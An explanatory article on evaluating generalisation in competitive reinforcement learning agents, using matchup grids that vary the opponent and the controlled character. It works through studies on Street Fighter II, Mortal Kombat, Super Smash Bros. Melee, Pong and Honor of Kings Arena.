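# Measuring generalisation in competitive reinforcement learning by changing the opponent and the controlled character

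## Background: agents, opponents, characters and what a score claims

Competitive reinforcement learning trains programs by trial and error to win games against an opponent. A program that wins nearly all its training matches may have learned the game or only how to beat one opponent with one character, and its training win rate looks the same either way. To find out which, researchers swap the opponent or give the program a different character to control after training, then count the wins again. Much of this work uses commercial games with large casts, including the mobile game Honor of Kings, the fighting games Street Fighter II and Super Smash Bros. Melee, and Pokémon.

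### What happens in a match

The agent is the program that learns. At every step it receives an observation, chooses an action and gets a numerical reward. Its policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that turns observations into actions, and training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward. *Reinforcement Learning*, a Princeton dissertation by Ding (2026), describes the central idea of the field as specifying the agent's goal while leaving open how it should behave.

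Street Fighter II makes a convenient example, because Li, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *FightLadder*, turned it and four other fighting games into a research platform. The observation is the screen as an image of 128 by 100 pixels, with several recent images stacked together. The agent combines one of eight movements with one of six attacks, or triggers one of its character's special moves. At the end the winner gets +1 and the loser −1. The two rewards always add up to zero, which makes this a zero-sum game: neither side can gain except at the other's expense. (For training, Li and colleagues also reward damage along the way, since their baseline methods learned poorly from wins and losses alone.)

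The win rate is the probability that one policy beats another, and researchers estimate it by playing many matches. If a win gives +1, a loss gives −1 and there are no draws, a win rate of p corresponds to an average reward of 2p − 1, so an agent that wins 90% of the time averages 0.8 per match. When draws are possible, the win rate alone doesn't determine the average reward. In *FootsiesGym*, McDonald, Tsang and Kerr (2026) built a much smaller fighting game, with 85 numbers as the observation, six actions, and a reward of +10 or −10. Both sides receive zero if time runs out. Against an opponent that never attacked, every match their agents didn't win timed out, so a middling win rate there reflected passivity rather than losses.

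The estimate also has a margin of error. In *For How Long Should We Be Punching?*, Nguyen, Driessens and Soemers (2026) played 100 games with each of their Street Fighter II agents. The agent that won 74% of its games had a 95% confidence interval of ±8.5 percentage points.

More matches shrink that margin, but a win rate is still relative to the opponents the agent faced. As Ding notes, an agent's total reward depends on the other side's policy as well as its own.

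### Where opponents come from

A scripted bot, usually the computer player built into a commercial game, follows hand-written rules. Because these rules stay fixed, Nguyen and colleagues treat the bot as part of the environment, which makes the match a single-player problem.

*A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) defines self-play as training an agent against copies or past versions of itself. Nobody has to script the opponents, and they improve as the agent does.

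Cross-play tests separately trained agents by having them play each other. It is necessary in competitive games because an agent that plays an exact copy of itself on equal terms breaks even on average, however good or bad it is. McDonald and colleagues ran each of four training methods five times and had every run of one method play 96 games against every run of another, for a total of 2,400 games per pair of methods. The term is also common in research on cooperative games, where *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020) calculates the cross-play score as the average over all pairs of different agents.

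### A single score as one term of an average

Before a match starts, each side has a character, or in Pokémon a team. Write c1 for the character that the tested agent controls and c2 for the one on the other side. The pair (c1, c2) is a setting, and it picks out a particular game G(c1, c2), because the characters' abilities determine what any action will do. Angliss, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *VGC-Bench*, a Pokémon benchmark, use this formulation. They draw both teams at random, each legal team being equally likely, and define the value of one policy against another as its expected result over those draws. If the opposing policy varies too, the agent's value becomes

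V(π) = Σ w(c1, c2, ν) · R(π, ν; c1, c2)

where π is the tested agent's policy, ν is an opposing policy, R is the expected result when π plays c1 against ν playing c2, and w is the probability of meeting that combination. The sum runs over all combinations, and the weights w add up to 1.

A score on one task is a single R from this sum. *Honor of Kings Arena* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2022) offers 20 heroes for each side, which gives 400 settings even with only one bot per hero as the opposition. If all 400 count equally, an agent with a perfect win rate in one setting could have an overall win rate anywhere from 0.25% to 100%. Using that one score to measure skill at the game assumes that the agent would score about the same in the other 399 settings.

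### The matchup grid

A matchup pairs a controlled character with an opponent. An opponent is a character together with the policy or script that plays it. The matchup grid lists every matchup, with controlled characters as rows and opponents as columns. The toy example below uses invented numbers for a game with three characters. Its two agents, X and Y, have trained only as the Knight against a scripted Knight.

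| Controlled character | Against Knight | Against Archer | Against Mage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | X 90%, Y 90% (training) | X 80%, Y 20% | X 70%, Y 10% |
| Archer | X 40%, Y 70% | X 30%, Y 10% | X 20%, Y 0% |
| Mage | X 30%, Y 60% | X 20%, Y 10% | X 10%, Y 0% |

The agents tie on the training matchup. X is far ahead on the opponent axis (the top row), where the controlled character stays fixed and the opponent changes. Y leads on the character axis (the left-hand column), where the opponent stays fixed and the controlled character changes. X might have learned to play a Knight well, while Y might have found a hole in the scripted Knight's defence that any character can exploit. Y's success would then be partly memorisation, meaning success that depends on features of the training matchup and disappears when they change.

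Which agent is better depends on the weights. Averaged over the whole grid, X wins 43% and Y wins 30%. For someone who will only play the Knight, X wins 80% and Y wins 40%. For someone who will only face the scripted Knight, X wins 53% and Y wins 73%, so Y is ahead. The right weights depend on what the agent is for, so they can't be determined from the grid.

Held-out matchups are those the experimenter keeps out of training and uses only for testing. In the toy case, these are eight of the nine cells. With more training matchups, there are more ways to divide the grid. An experimenter can hold out a whole column, so that the opponent is new, or a whole row, so that the controlled character is new. They can also hold out one cell whose row and column both appear elsewhere in training, such as Knight against Archer when the agent has already played Knight against Mage and Mage against Archer.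 Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, call this last case combinatorial interpolation. Only the combination is new, so it is a milder test than an opponent the agent has never seen.

Whether a matchup counts as held-out depends on everything the agent learned from, and modern training often has several stages. In *Faynt*, Janati, Kuzmin and colleagues (2026) applied reinforcement learning to their Melee agents only in matches of the character Fox against Fox (a mirror match), then tested them with all 26 characters. But the agents had first learned to imitate people from about 840,000 replays of ranked games, so the other 25 characters were new only to the reinforcement learning stage. Comparisons between agents with different training histories need a stricter rule. Angliss and colleagues test generalisation only on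 teams that none of the compared agents trained with.

The generalisation gap is the score on training matchups minus the score on held-out ones. Over all eight held-out cells, X averages 37.5% and Y 22.5%, which gives gaps of 52.5 and 67.5 points. It is more informative to split the gap by axis. X loses 15 points when the opponent changes and 55 when its own character does, while Y loses 75 and 25. Some studies plot the two scores instead of subtracting them. *Beyond Static Evaluation* (2026), which tests game strategies evolved with language models, plots each strategy's average win rate against five training opponents on the horizontal axis and against five unseen ones on the vertical axis, so a strategy with a positive gap falls below the diagonal.

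Kirk and colleagues recommend the gap only as a supplement to the held-out score. The gap can mislead on its own, because an agent that presses buttons at random may lose everywhere and so have a gap of about zero. If the held-out matchups happen to be harder, even an agent that has memorised nothing will show a gap. Ratings and corrected gaps are meant to address such problems, but calculating them requires a grid of results.

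### Three things that "a new opponent" can mean

The phrase "a new opponent" covers at least three different changes, and papers do not always keep them apart.

One way to change the opponent is to give it a new character but keep the same script. This is the assumption in the top row of the toy grid, and it is roughly what happens when a Street Fighter agent trained against the built-in Ryu meets the built-in Guile. "Same script" is often a simplification, though. Wei and colleagues report that the developers of Honor of Kings wrote the bot's rules separately for each hero, so a change of hero brings both new abilities and new behaviour. If the agent then loses, we can't tell from the result alone whether the abilities or the behaviour caused the loss.

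Another change is a new policy with the same character. The agent has seen the opponent's abilities before, but not this way of using them. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), a test suite for groups of agents, isolates the same kind of change outside two-sided games. Its agents know the world and its rules from training, but in the test they meet unfamiliar individuals.

Another way to change the opponent is to use a stronger version of the same policy. Street Fighter's built-in player has difficulty levels, and Wei and colleagues supply trained opponents of several strengths for the same hero. A drop in win rate here may be very weak evidence about generalisation, since a stronger opponent should win more often.

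An experiment can easily mix these changes. When Nguyen and colleagues moved their Ryu agents to eleven other characters, each new character had its own difficulty level, from Guile at level 1 to Bison at level 15. Win rates fell as the level rose. Some of that fall must be due to the characters and some to the difficulty, but the design cannot separate the two effects.

### Testing with and without further training

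A zero-shot test puts the agent into a held-out matchup with no further training and no data from that matchup. An agent whose policy has a memory may still adapt within a match, as Kirk and colleagues state explicitly, but it may not carry what it learns from one test match to the next. The alternative is to fine-tune the agent by continuing its training on the new matchup before testing it.

The two can give very different pictures of the same agent. Nguyen and colleagues trained one that chooses both its action and how long to hold it, for 10 million steps against the built-in Ryu. Zero-shot, it won about 25% of its games on average against the eleven other characters. After a further 2 million steps against each of them separately, the average was 58%. Against Blanka it went from 5% to 100%, and against Vega only from 0% to 20%. (With 20 games per matchup, small differences mean nothing.)

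The second figure reflects both how good a starting point the old policy makes and what the agent learned afresh. Separating the two would require a control, such as an untrained agent given the same 2 million steps. The study's reference is instead a closely related agent that could reach 100% against any of the characters when trained from scratch against that character alone for the full 10 million steps. An agent trained for one character or one matchup is a specialist. The specialist's result shows that the matchup is winnable, so an unbeatable opponent cannot explain a low zero-shot score, but it doesn't show how much the fine-tuned agent benefited from its training against Ryu.

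### Why game characters suit this purpose

Many single-agent benchmarks generate variety from a random seed, which changes the layout, the obstacles and much else at once. Kirk and colleagues object that when the score falls on new levels, experimenters cannot tell which change was responsible. Experimenters can, however, set the characters by hand. Li and colleagues name each scenario after its two fighters, as in `sf_ryu_vs_ryu`, and replacing either fighter creates a new test.

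Changing the opponent or the controlled character leaves the rest of the match the same. Heroes in Honor of Kings differ in their abilities, but they all win by destroying the same enemy base in the same game engine, and Wei and colleagues give the agent its observations in one format for all heroes. A test on another game would also change the screen, the rules and the goal, so a failure there would be much harder to interpret.

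Characters are an awkward test variable because, unlike difficulty levels, they have no order. An experimenter can test difficulty levels slightly beyond the training range and then further beyond it, but there is no agreed scale for how close each hero is to the Knight. The names in a grid are therefore not enough to tell in advance how far a held-out cell is from what the agent trained on.

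## Why a high score against one opponent can mislead

Agent Y in the toy grid may have won 90% of its training matches only because the scripted Knight had a hole in its defence. This can happen even when training works correctly, because the training algorithm reinforces whatever raises the reward, and exploiting one opponent's weakness can raise it as much as real skill does.

### How a fixed opponent becomes part of the environment

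In a two-sided game, what happens next depends on the current state s, the agent's action a and the opponent's action b. Li and colleagues write this as a probability P(s′ | s, a, b), where s′ is the next state. Now suppose the opponent follows a policy ν that never changes, so that in state s it picks action b with probability ν(b | s). The agent is then in effect playing alone in a world where

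P_ν(s′ | s, a) = Σ_b ν(b | s) · P(s′ | s, a, b)

The sum runs over everything the opponent might do, and b has dropped out of the left-hand side. For the agent, the opponent's habits now have the same standing as gravity or the edge of the arena. They are regularities in how the world reacts to a button press. (If the opponent keeps track of something hidden, the state has to include that too, but the argument is the same.)

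A best response to an opponent ν is a policy that gets the highest expected reward against ν. Training moves the agent towards a best response, and the definition doesn't cover play against any other opponent.

Suppose a rock-paper-scissors opponent plays rock 40% of the time and paper and scissors 30% each. Choosing at random against it earns zero on average. Always playing paper wins 40% of rounds and loses 30%, for an average of +0.1, and no policy does better. An ideal learner therefore ends up always playing paper, even though its opponent was close to unpredictable, and will lose every round to anyone who plays scissors.

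In a richer game, a best response might well include skills that work against nearly every opponent, such as blocking. But two policies that win equally often against the training opponent get the same reward, even if one wins by blocking and the other by a trick that works only on that opponent. The agent usually learns whichever is easier to find.

A fixed opponent also limits the situations the agent encounters. *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* (2026) compares several sources of training opponents for a card game, including a hand-written strategy that always makes the same choice in the same position. The paper hypothesises that such an opponent keeps steering games into the positions its rules favour. If so, a different opponent would lead the agent into positions it has rarely practised.

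The Atari game Pong is the clearest example because researchers worked out what the agents had memorised. Each side moves a paddle up and down to return a ball, and the first to 21 points wins. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) describes agents whose decision rules people can read, and reports that the Pong agent was lining up its paddle with the opponent's and ignoring the ball. This works because the built-in opponent follows the ball's height with a small delay, so its paddle is a good guide to where the ball is.

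Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, tested ordinary agents on a version of Pong where the opponent stands still while the ball is travelling towards the agent. This doesn't make the opponent a better player, but an agent trained with DQN, a standard algorithm, went from winning by 19 points to losing by 15. One trained with PPO, another standard algorithm, went from winning by 18 to losing by 15. An agent trained with a third algorithm, IMPALA, and a more complex network only slipped from winning by 9 to winning by 6, so a large drop isn't inevitable. In *HackAtari* (2024), agents that trained on the changed game from the start mastered it.

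An earlier Pong study, *Architecting and Visualizing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (2021), shows how misleading the training score can be for such agents. Agents trained against an opponent that always tracked the ball often reached the winning 21 points after about 6,000 training iterations. The same kind of agent trained against an opponent that tracked the ball only part of the time never got above 15 points in 10,000 iterations. Yet the agents with the higher training scores did no better than random actions when they played against the part-time tracker or a person.

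### Mortal Kombat, 2016

In *Playing SNES in the Retro Learning Environment*, Bhonker, Rozenberg and Hubara (2016) released software for training agents on Super Nintendo games. Most of their games have no second learning player, but agents could play against each other in the fighting game Mortal Kombat.

The researchers began with DQN and two refinements of it, Double DQN and Dueling Double DQN. In the paper's main results, where each agent plays the game's built-in player, DQN averages about 84,000 points, Double DQN 56,000 and Dueling Double DQN 169,000, compared with 132,000 for an expert human. The researchers then had agents of the three kinds, all trained against the built-in player, play each other in 50 matches per pair. The large differences mostly vanished, with Dueling Double DQN beating DQN 28 times and Double DQN only 26 times. Double DQN beat DQN 33 times, despite scoring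 lower against the built-in player.

Bhonker and colleagues explain that the agents had learned policies that didn't require them to move towards the opponent. Presumably the built-in player came to them. When two such agents met, they often barely interacted, and the result was close to random.

In the second experiment, the researchers took the Double DQN agent and continued its training against the Dueling Double DQN agent. It then won 28 of 30 games, apparently against this rival, though the paper's wording leaves some doubt. Back against the built-in player, its average fell from about 17,000 to about −22,000. (The 17,000 is hard to square with the 56,000 in the main results, but the fall below zero is dramatic from either starting point.)

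Bhonker and colleagues call this catastrophic forgetting, the loss of an old ability while a neural network learns a new one. It differs slightly from the failure in Pong because this agent had met the situation before and had once been able to score against the built-in player. The best-response account still explains it. Once training no longer included the built-in player, the reward didn't depend on doing well against it, and nothing protected the old ability from being overwritten.

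The third experiment compared two Dueling Double DQN agents. One trained against three opponents in rotation: the built-in player, a trained DQN agent and a trained Dueling DQN agent. The other trained against only the built-in player on its default "medium" setting.

| Agent | Default score | Built-in player on "very hard" (unseen) |
|---|---|---|
| Trained against the built-in player only | 169,633 | −33,266 |
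| Trained against three alternating opponents | 162,966 | 83,400 |

Training with more variety lowered the agent's score by about 4% on the default setting but raised it by more than 116,000 points on "very hard". Someone who looked only at the default scores would have picked the wrong agent, with little reason to doubt the choice.

Bhonker and colleagues conclude that the agent learned to generalise to unseen policies. This is a little strong, since "very hard" is a tougher setting of an opponent that both agents had already faced. A test against a differently written opponent would have been better evidence.

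### Super Smash Bros. Melee, 2017

Firoiu, Whitney and Tenenbaum (2017), in *Beating the World's Best at Super Smash Bros. Melee*, trained two kinds of agent against the same built-in player, set to its highest difficulty. Both sides played Captain Falcon on one stage. In Melee, players score by knocking each other off the stage. The reward was +1 for a knock-out and −1 for being knocked out, plus a small amount for damage.

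Both kinds of agent beat the built-in player and reached similar average rewards within a day, but with very different strategies. The actor-critic agents, which learn a policy directly, attacked and counter-attacked much as people do. The Q-learning agents, which learn to predict the future reward of each action, consistently exploited the built-in player by moving to the edge of the stage and letting it start a two-hit attack. The first hit landed and slightly reduced the agent's reward, but the second missed and carried the built-in player off the stage to its death.

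Someone had to watch the matches to see this difference, because the reward curves alone would not have revealed it. Human-looking play also did not guarantee wider skill. Firoiu and colleagues judged that none of these agents would challenge even a low-level competitive player, because the agents had never faced an opponent who played like one.

The researchers then trained an actor-critic agent by self-play for two weeks and took it to two tournaments. Against ten ranked professionals, it scored 65 knock-outs and suffered 36. It reacted within 33 milliseconds, while people need more than 200, so some of that margin came from faster reactions. Then one player tried crouching at the edge of the stage. The agent did not attack and eventually fell off the other side.

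Firoiu and colleagues suspect the agent behaved oddly because it had only played old copies of itself, none of which crouched there. To add variety, they trained six networks against each other, each with its own character. These didn't show the odd behaviour, and later agents trained against the six found no comparable trick, so the researchers tentatively declared the problem solved. The change introduced new characters and new policies together, so it is unclear which helped. A person found the original weakness, so the later agents' failure to find another is less reassuring than a failure by people would be.

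In self-play, an agent trains against an opponent that is also learning, but that opponent can be just as narrow as a fixed one. *Territory Paint Wars* (Singh, 2026) measured this in a small game where two players claim squares on a grid. Two networks learned by playing each other. After 8,000 matches, one of them won 73.5% of its games against a player that moved at random. After 12,000 matches, it won only 21.6%, far worse than a second random player would have done. Throughout this decline, the two networks' win rate against each other stayed near 50%.

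Singh made the random player the opponent in 20% of training matches, which raised the average win rate against it to 77.1% over ten runs. This fixed the collapse, but the 77.1% is no longer a held-out score because the agent now trains against the random player.

The shape of a training curve doesn't show whether a player has gained general skill either. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained language models to play simple games. Against one fixed rival model, the win rate rose from 0% to 62.5%, while in self-play it stayed between 50% and 53% against a slightly older copy. Liu and colleagues interpret the rise as exploitation of the rival. But an improving player's win rate would also rise, and the curves for Singh's networks stayed flat while their play got much worse. The better evidence in *SPIRAL* is that training against fixed rivals produced smaller gains on other games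 and reasoning tests than self-play did.

### Street Fighter II, 2026

Nguyen and colleagues were studying reaction time, and their results on new opponents are the clearest of the three. Their agents played Street Fighter II, which runs at 60 frames per second. The frame-skip is the number of frames an agent holds an action before choosing the next, so an agent with a frame-skip of 60 makes one decision per second. Some agents had a fixed frame-skip, some got a random one at each decision, and some chose their own.

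All the agents trained as Ryu against the built-in Ryu. They were then tested zero-shot on the eleven other characters, with 20 games per matchup. The averages below give each of the eleven characters equal weight.

| Frame-skip | Win rate against Ryu | Average against the eleven others | Characters beaten at least once | Best new matchup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, 4 | 74% | 14% | 7 | Ken, 85% |
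| Fixed, 8 | 89% | 11% | 5 | Zangief, 90% |
| Fixed, 16 | 100% | 7% | 4 | Bison, 60% |
| Fixed, 60 | 100% | 10% | 4 | Ken, 70% |
| Random, 4–8 | 79% | 7% | 4 | Guile, 30% |
| Random, 4–16 | 80% | 33% | 11 | Guile, 100% |
| Chosen by agent, 4–16 | 83% | 25% | 7 | Guile, 100% |
| Chosen by agent, 4–16 or 32 | 100% | 22% | 7 | Guile, 100% |

The agents with fixed frame-skips of 16 and 60 won every game against Ryu but few against anyone else. The agent with a random frame-skip of 4–16 lost a fifth of its games against Ryu, but it had the best average elsewhere and was the only one to beat all eleven characters at least once. For these agents, the ranking on the training matchup is the reverse of the ranking on new ones. The last agent in the table is an exception, since it was perfect against Ryu and still averaged 22% elsewhere. Across all the agents, the score against Ryu barely predicts the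 score on new matchups.

The agents' behaviour fits the best-response account. Nguyen and colleagues found that one agent, which chose its own frame-skip, kept repeating the same few actions. The built-in Ryu is vulnerable to this. Long frame-skips make such a strategy easier to learn because the agent has fewer decisions to get right, and this agent mostly picked long ones, whatever its health or distance from the opponent. When the researchers continued its training against other characters, it still relied overwhelmingly on a single special move at any one time, but that move changed with the opponent.

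Random timing on its own can't be what prevents memorisation, because the agent with a random frame-skip of 4–8 averaged only 7%, even though random timing would stop a trick that needs exact timing from working.

Differences in difficulty between the new characters can't fully explain the results either. The agent with a fixed frame-skip of 16 won 60% of the time against Bison, the hardest of the eleven, but no more than 5% against any of the others. It seems to have learned a trick that also happened to work on Bison.

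The matchups were also winnable, since against each character, specialists of the type in the table's last row reached 100%. Nguyen and colleagues take this as a sign that every built-in character may have its own exploitable weakness. If so, those specialists may be no more general than the agents that were perfect against Ryu.

Each agent played 220 games, so the gap between averages of 7% and 33% is too large to be due to luck in the matches. Luck in training is harder to rule out because the study appears to report one training run per setting.

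### When beating the given opponent is the task

One could object that all these agents did what they were rewarded for, which was to beat a particular opponent. Luring Melee's built-in player off the stage is clever play, and Firoiu and colleagues call it "fairly impressive".

 

A high score against a fixed set of opponents is a suitable measure when the agent will face no others. To finish Street Fighter II's single-player mode, an agent only has to beat the built-in characters, so a best response to them is enough, even if it works by exploiting their scripts. Li and colleagues trained an agent for this purpose, matching it more often against the characters it lost to most. It beat each of the twelve built-in characters with a win rate close to 1 and finished the whole game in over 60% of attempts.

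The objection fails when people use the score to support a claim about other opponents, such as "this agent plays Street Fighter well". An agent can also exploit a suspected habit while limiting its loss if the opponent turns out not to have it. *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies* describes poker strategies that do this. In Texas Hold'em, they were much more robust than best responses and still profited from the habit. The Mortal Kombat agent with three opponents shows a similar trade-off, with a 4% loss in its default score.

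A single opponent can be a fair test of wider skill if players can be strictly ranked by strength. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (2020) calls a game monotonic when A beating B and B beating C always implies that A beats C. In such a game, an agent that beats a strong bot also beats everyone the bot beats. This fails in rock-paper-scissors, where each move beats one other and loses to the third. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (2019) shows that the games it studies can be split into a part that follows a ranking and a part that is cyclic. A score against one opponent is a weaker measure of wider skill when the cyclic part is larger.

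Mortal Kombat seems to have a cyclic part. The retrained agent beat its rival, agents of the rival's type did very well against the built-in player, and the built-in player came out ahead of the retrained agent. (This assumes that the 28 wins were against the rival, and that the rival hadn't lost its own ability against the built-in player.)

How much the two sides interfere with each other also matters. *PillagerBench* (2025) tests teams of language-model agents in Minecraft. Self-play made the tested team worse against unfamiliar opponents in a scenario where the opponent's strategy mattered a lot, but it could improve the team's results against them in a scenario that let each side work mostly independently.

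A fixed opponent is most useful as a test when the agent never trains against it. Singh's random player was very weak, but matches against it exposed a collapse that the networks' matches against each other had hidden, and Singh recommends such outside checks for all self-play training. A recent StarCraft study, *SLICR* (2026), uses a set of frozen opponents instead of one, some learned and some scripted, and explicitly divides them into seen and unseen.

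Finally, testers need to know what their opponent does. In the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a team of agents fights enemy units, which the challenge's makers say are controlled by StarCraft II's built-in player on "very difficult". *SMAClite* (2023) reports a check of this setting, made because the enemy seemed suspiciously simple. Changing only the difficulty setting did not change the enemy's behaviour, and random agents earned identical rewards to at least ten decimal places. After further checks, the paper concludes that the built-in player never gives the enemy units any orders. The units follow a single instruction in the map file to advance towards a given point and attack.

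## Honor of Kings Arena: testing both axes in one game

Nguyen and colleagues changed the opponent in Street Fighter II but had their agents play Ryu throughout. Honor of Kings Arena, which Wei and colleagues released in 2022, lets researchers change the opponent and the controlled hero separately. Wei and colleagues trained one policy and tested it first against new opponents and then in control of new heroes.

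### The environment

Each match has one hero per side. A hero earns gold and experience by destroying turrets and killing the enemy hero and creeps (small computer-controlled soldiers). To win, a hero must destroy a turret and then the crystal in the enemy base. The agent acts every 133 milliseconds, which Wei and colleagues chose to match the response time of top amateur players.

The commercial game has more than 100 heroes, and the Arena supports 20 of them. Wei and colleagues arrange the resulting 20 × 20 = 400 tasks in a matchup grid. They compare moving along a row to robot benchmarks where one arm performs many tasks, and they regard moving down a column as the extra challenge of competitive games.

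The default opponent is a scripted bot. It uses a different behaviour tree for each hero, a branching set of rules that selects an action for the current situation. The game's designers intended it to play like a human at Gold level, the third-lowest of eight ranks. Wei and colleagues treat Gold as entry level, so an agent that beats the bot most of the time is still far from expert play.

Matches of three against three or five against five are more popular among human players, but Wei and colleagues left them out because success would also depend on how well heroes cooperate, which makes generalisation harder to evaluate. The grid would also become unmanageable, since twenty heroes form 1,140 teams of three, and pairing every team with every other gives about 1.3 million matchups.

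### One Diaochan policy, two tests

Wei and colleagues used PPO to train a policy to play the hero Diaochan against the scripted Diaochan. It won about 90% of matches in that cell of the grid. They then tested the policy zero-shot on the rest of that cell's row and column, with 98 matches per task. The policy kept playing Diaochan along the row, while the scripted opponent changed to each of the other heroes. It controlled each of the other heroes down the column, against the scripted Diaochan. The row and column together cover 39 of the 400 cells.

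The win rate fell dramatically both when the opponent changed and when the controlled hero changed. The policy never won against Peiqinhu or Shangguanwaner, and never won when controlling either of them. The paper shows the other results as bars, without printed values or averages, and draws no conclusion about which axis is harder.

These results are more reliable than the Street Fighter ones in one respect, because Wei and colleagues repeated the experiment with five random seeds. With 98 matches, the margin of error is about 6 percentage points at a 90% win rate and about 10 points at 50%. A policy that wins none of 98 matches could still have a true win rate of up to about 3%.

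Only the controlled hero is new down the column, but each new opposing hero along the row also comes with its own script. The scripts may differ in quality as well as behaviour, because "Gold level" is a design target that some may meet better than others. Keeping Diaochan as the opponent and replacing only her script with a trained policy could separate the effect of the script from that of the hero.

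Wei and colleagues attribute the failure on the character axis to the controls, since the same buttons trigger different skills for different heroes. The observation format may be another cause, and it could affect both axes. Every hero's observation has the same layout, which lets one network read every matchup, but part of that layout is reserved for particular heroes. For example, 11 numbers describe the positions and effects of Diaochan's skills, and 7 describe Luna's attack. If Luna's numbers stay at zero whenever both sides play Diaochan, training never adjusts the network weights that multiply them, so those weights keep their random starting values. When Luna appears, her numbers pass through these untrained weights and may disturb the rest of the network.

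Equipment is another possible cause. Heroes buy items with gold, and the best items depend on the opponent, so a player facing a mage might buy magic resistance. The agent's actions don't include purchases, and Wei and colleagues fixed the buying order for their main experiments, so even a policy that recognised an unfamiliar hero could not have bought different equipment to counter it.

### Five starting heroes

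In an appendix, Wei and colleagues repeat the direct transfer test from five starting points. They trained each policy to play one hero against a scripted version of the same hero, then changed the opponent or the controlled hero. The policies trained on Luna and Buzhihuowu did better than the rest against the four other heroes. On the character axis, the Buzhihuowu policy did best.

The size of the drop therefore depends on the starting hero, and the Diaochan result shouldn't be taken as typical of PPO. Changing the starting hero also changes the row and column being tested, so the result doesn't by itself show that Buzhihuowu teaches more transferable skills. The policy may do well along its row because Buzhihuowu is a strong hero to control. If the scripted Buzhihuowu was the opponent throughout the character test, as the scripted Diaochan was in the main experiment, high scores down that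 column could mean that this bot is easy to beat.

### Training on five tasks

Wei and colleagues tried two remedies, multi-task training and distillation. In multi-task training, one policy trains on five tasks instead of one. For the opponent axis, the policy controlled Diaochan against scripted versions of Diaochan, Buzhihuowu, Luna, Ganjiangmoye and Zhongkui. For the character axis, it controlled each of those five heroes against the scripted Diaochan. Distillation trains a single student network to copy five policies, each trained separately on one of the tasks. In the version used here, the student plays the games and learns to make the choices its teachers would make in the situations it reaches.

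They then tested the resulting policies on all 20 tasks of the row or column, and reported that both remedies improved performance "in all the test tasks" by similar amounts. Five of those 20 were training tasks, so only improvement on the other 15 is evidence of generalisation.

An average over all 20 tasks would hide this difference. If a policy goes from 0% to 100% on the four added training tasks and doesn't change on the others, its average rises by 20 points even though it generalises no better.

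For the 15 held-out tasks, the written evidence is thin. The opponent-axis chart outlines the five training tasks in blue, so readers can pick them out, but Wei and colleagues do not discuss the two groups separately or give an average for either. They also report that the win rates for Peiqinhu and Shangguanwaner are "constantly zero" on both axes, apparently whichever method produced the policy. Both heroes are held out, so at most 13 of the 15 held-out tasks on each axis can have improved, and the claim about all the test tasks is too strong. (A few paragraphs later, the paper refers to "many tasks" instead.)

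At the other extreme, both remedies came close to 100% on some tasks. For both axes, Wei and colleagues give the example of Buzhihuowu, which was in the training set. Its near-perfect score is evidence that one network can learn several matchups at once, but it doesn't measure how well the network handles new ones.

### Cells stuck at 0% or 100%

Scores at the extremes also make methods hard to compare. Two policies that both win every match against a Gold-level bot, or both lose every match, get the same score even if one is much better. Buzhihuowu's scores are near the maximum whether the policy faces the hero or controls it, so a one-sided matchup is unlikely to explain them. More likely, the scripted bots are too weak to test a policy that has practised against them.

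Wei and colleagues therefore released trained opponents of several strengths for different heroes. They illustrate the idea with a Diaochan agent at successive stages of training, which they match against Buzhihuowu opponents of different levels. With only the level-3 opponent, they warn, it would be hard to tell how good the agent was at each stage. A range of levels makes it likelier that at least one opponent gives an informative result. (They also recommend Elo ratings, which combine results against many opponents.)

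Stronger opponents help only when the win rate is close to 100%. When it is zero, testers need a weaker opponent, perhaps a policy from early in training, or a finer measure than winning, such as damage to the turret. To test generalisation with graded opponents, an experimenter must keep the level fixed while changing the hero, and must know that "level 3" means about the same strength for each hero.

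### Hokoff: the same axes with recorded matches

In *Hokoff*, Qu, Wang and colleagues (2024) used graded opponents for a larger set of tests. They studied offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from a fixed collection of recorded matches and cannot play any itself until the test. They recorded matches between trained models, usually 1,000 per dataset, and trained several kinds of agent on each dataset with three random seeds.

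For one-against-one matches, Qu and colleagues prepared eight opponents, numbered from level 0 to level 7. Each beats the one below it, but the margin varies. Level 3 beats level 2 in 59% of matches, while level 4 beats level 3 in 97%. They measured these win rates only with the hero Luban on both sides, and they caution that the figures may not hold for other heroes.

Luban is also the default hero for training. The tests on varied heroes draw at random from a pool of five: Luban, Direnjie, Houyi, Makeboluo and Gongsunli. This is a fairly mild test, because all five are marksmen, heroes that attack from long range. The pool also includes the training hero, so if all five are equally likely, about a fifth of the test matches aren't new.

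The simplest method tested is behaviour cloning, which trains a network to predict the recorded player's action in each situation. A clone trained on evenly matched level-1 Luban games won 33% of its matches against the level-1 Luban. It won 6% when it controlled heroes from the pool against Luban, and 58% when it controlled Luban against opponents from the pool.

Judged by these scores alone, the clone appears to have no trouble with new opponents and almost no ability to control new heroes. The generalisation gap is 27 points on the character axis and −25 points on the opponent axis. Such a large negative gap is suspicious because it would mean that the clone is much better at matchups it never practised.

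The training data help to explain this. Qu and colleagues confirm in an appendix that they tested controlled heroes by reusing the clone trained on the ordinary Luban dataset, which contains no other hero. They say the test of opposing heroes also reused existing models. They also made datasets with varied heroes and trained other clones on those. The Luban clone can be compared with a clone trained on the whole pool of heroes and with the model that played the recorded matches.

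| | One against one, controlled hero varies | One against one, opposing hero varies | Three against three, controlled team varies | Three against three, opposing team varies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded model, default heroes on both sides | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Recorded model, varied heroes | 23% | 77% | 74% | 26% |
| Clone trained on varied heroes | 8% | 59% | 57% | 9% |
| Clone trained on default heroes only | 6% | 58% | 17% | 21% |

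### Why the two axes came out so differently

In the second row of the one-against-one columns, the recorded model won 23% of matches when it controlled a hero from the pool against Luban, and 77% when it controlled Luban against the pool. The two figures add up to 100%, as they should if equally good models play both sides, because they describe the same pairings from opposite sides. At this level of play, Luban is much stronger than the average hero in the pool.

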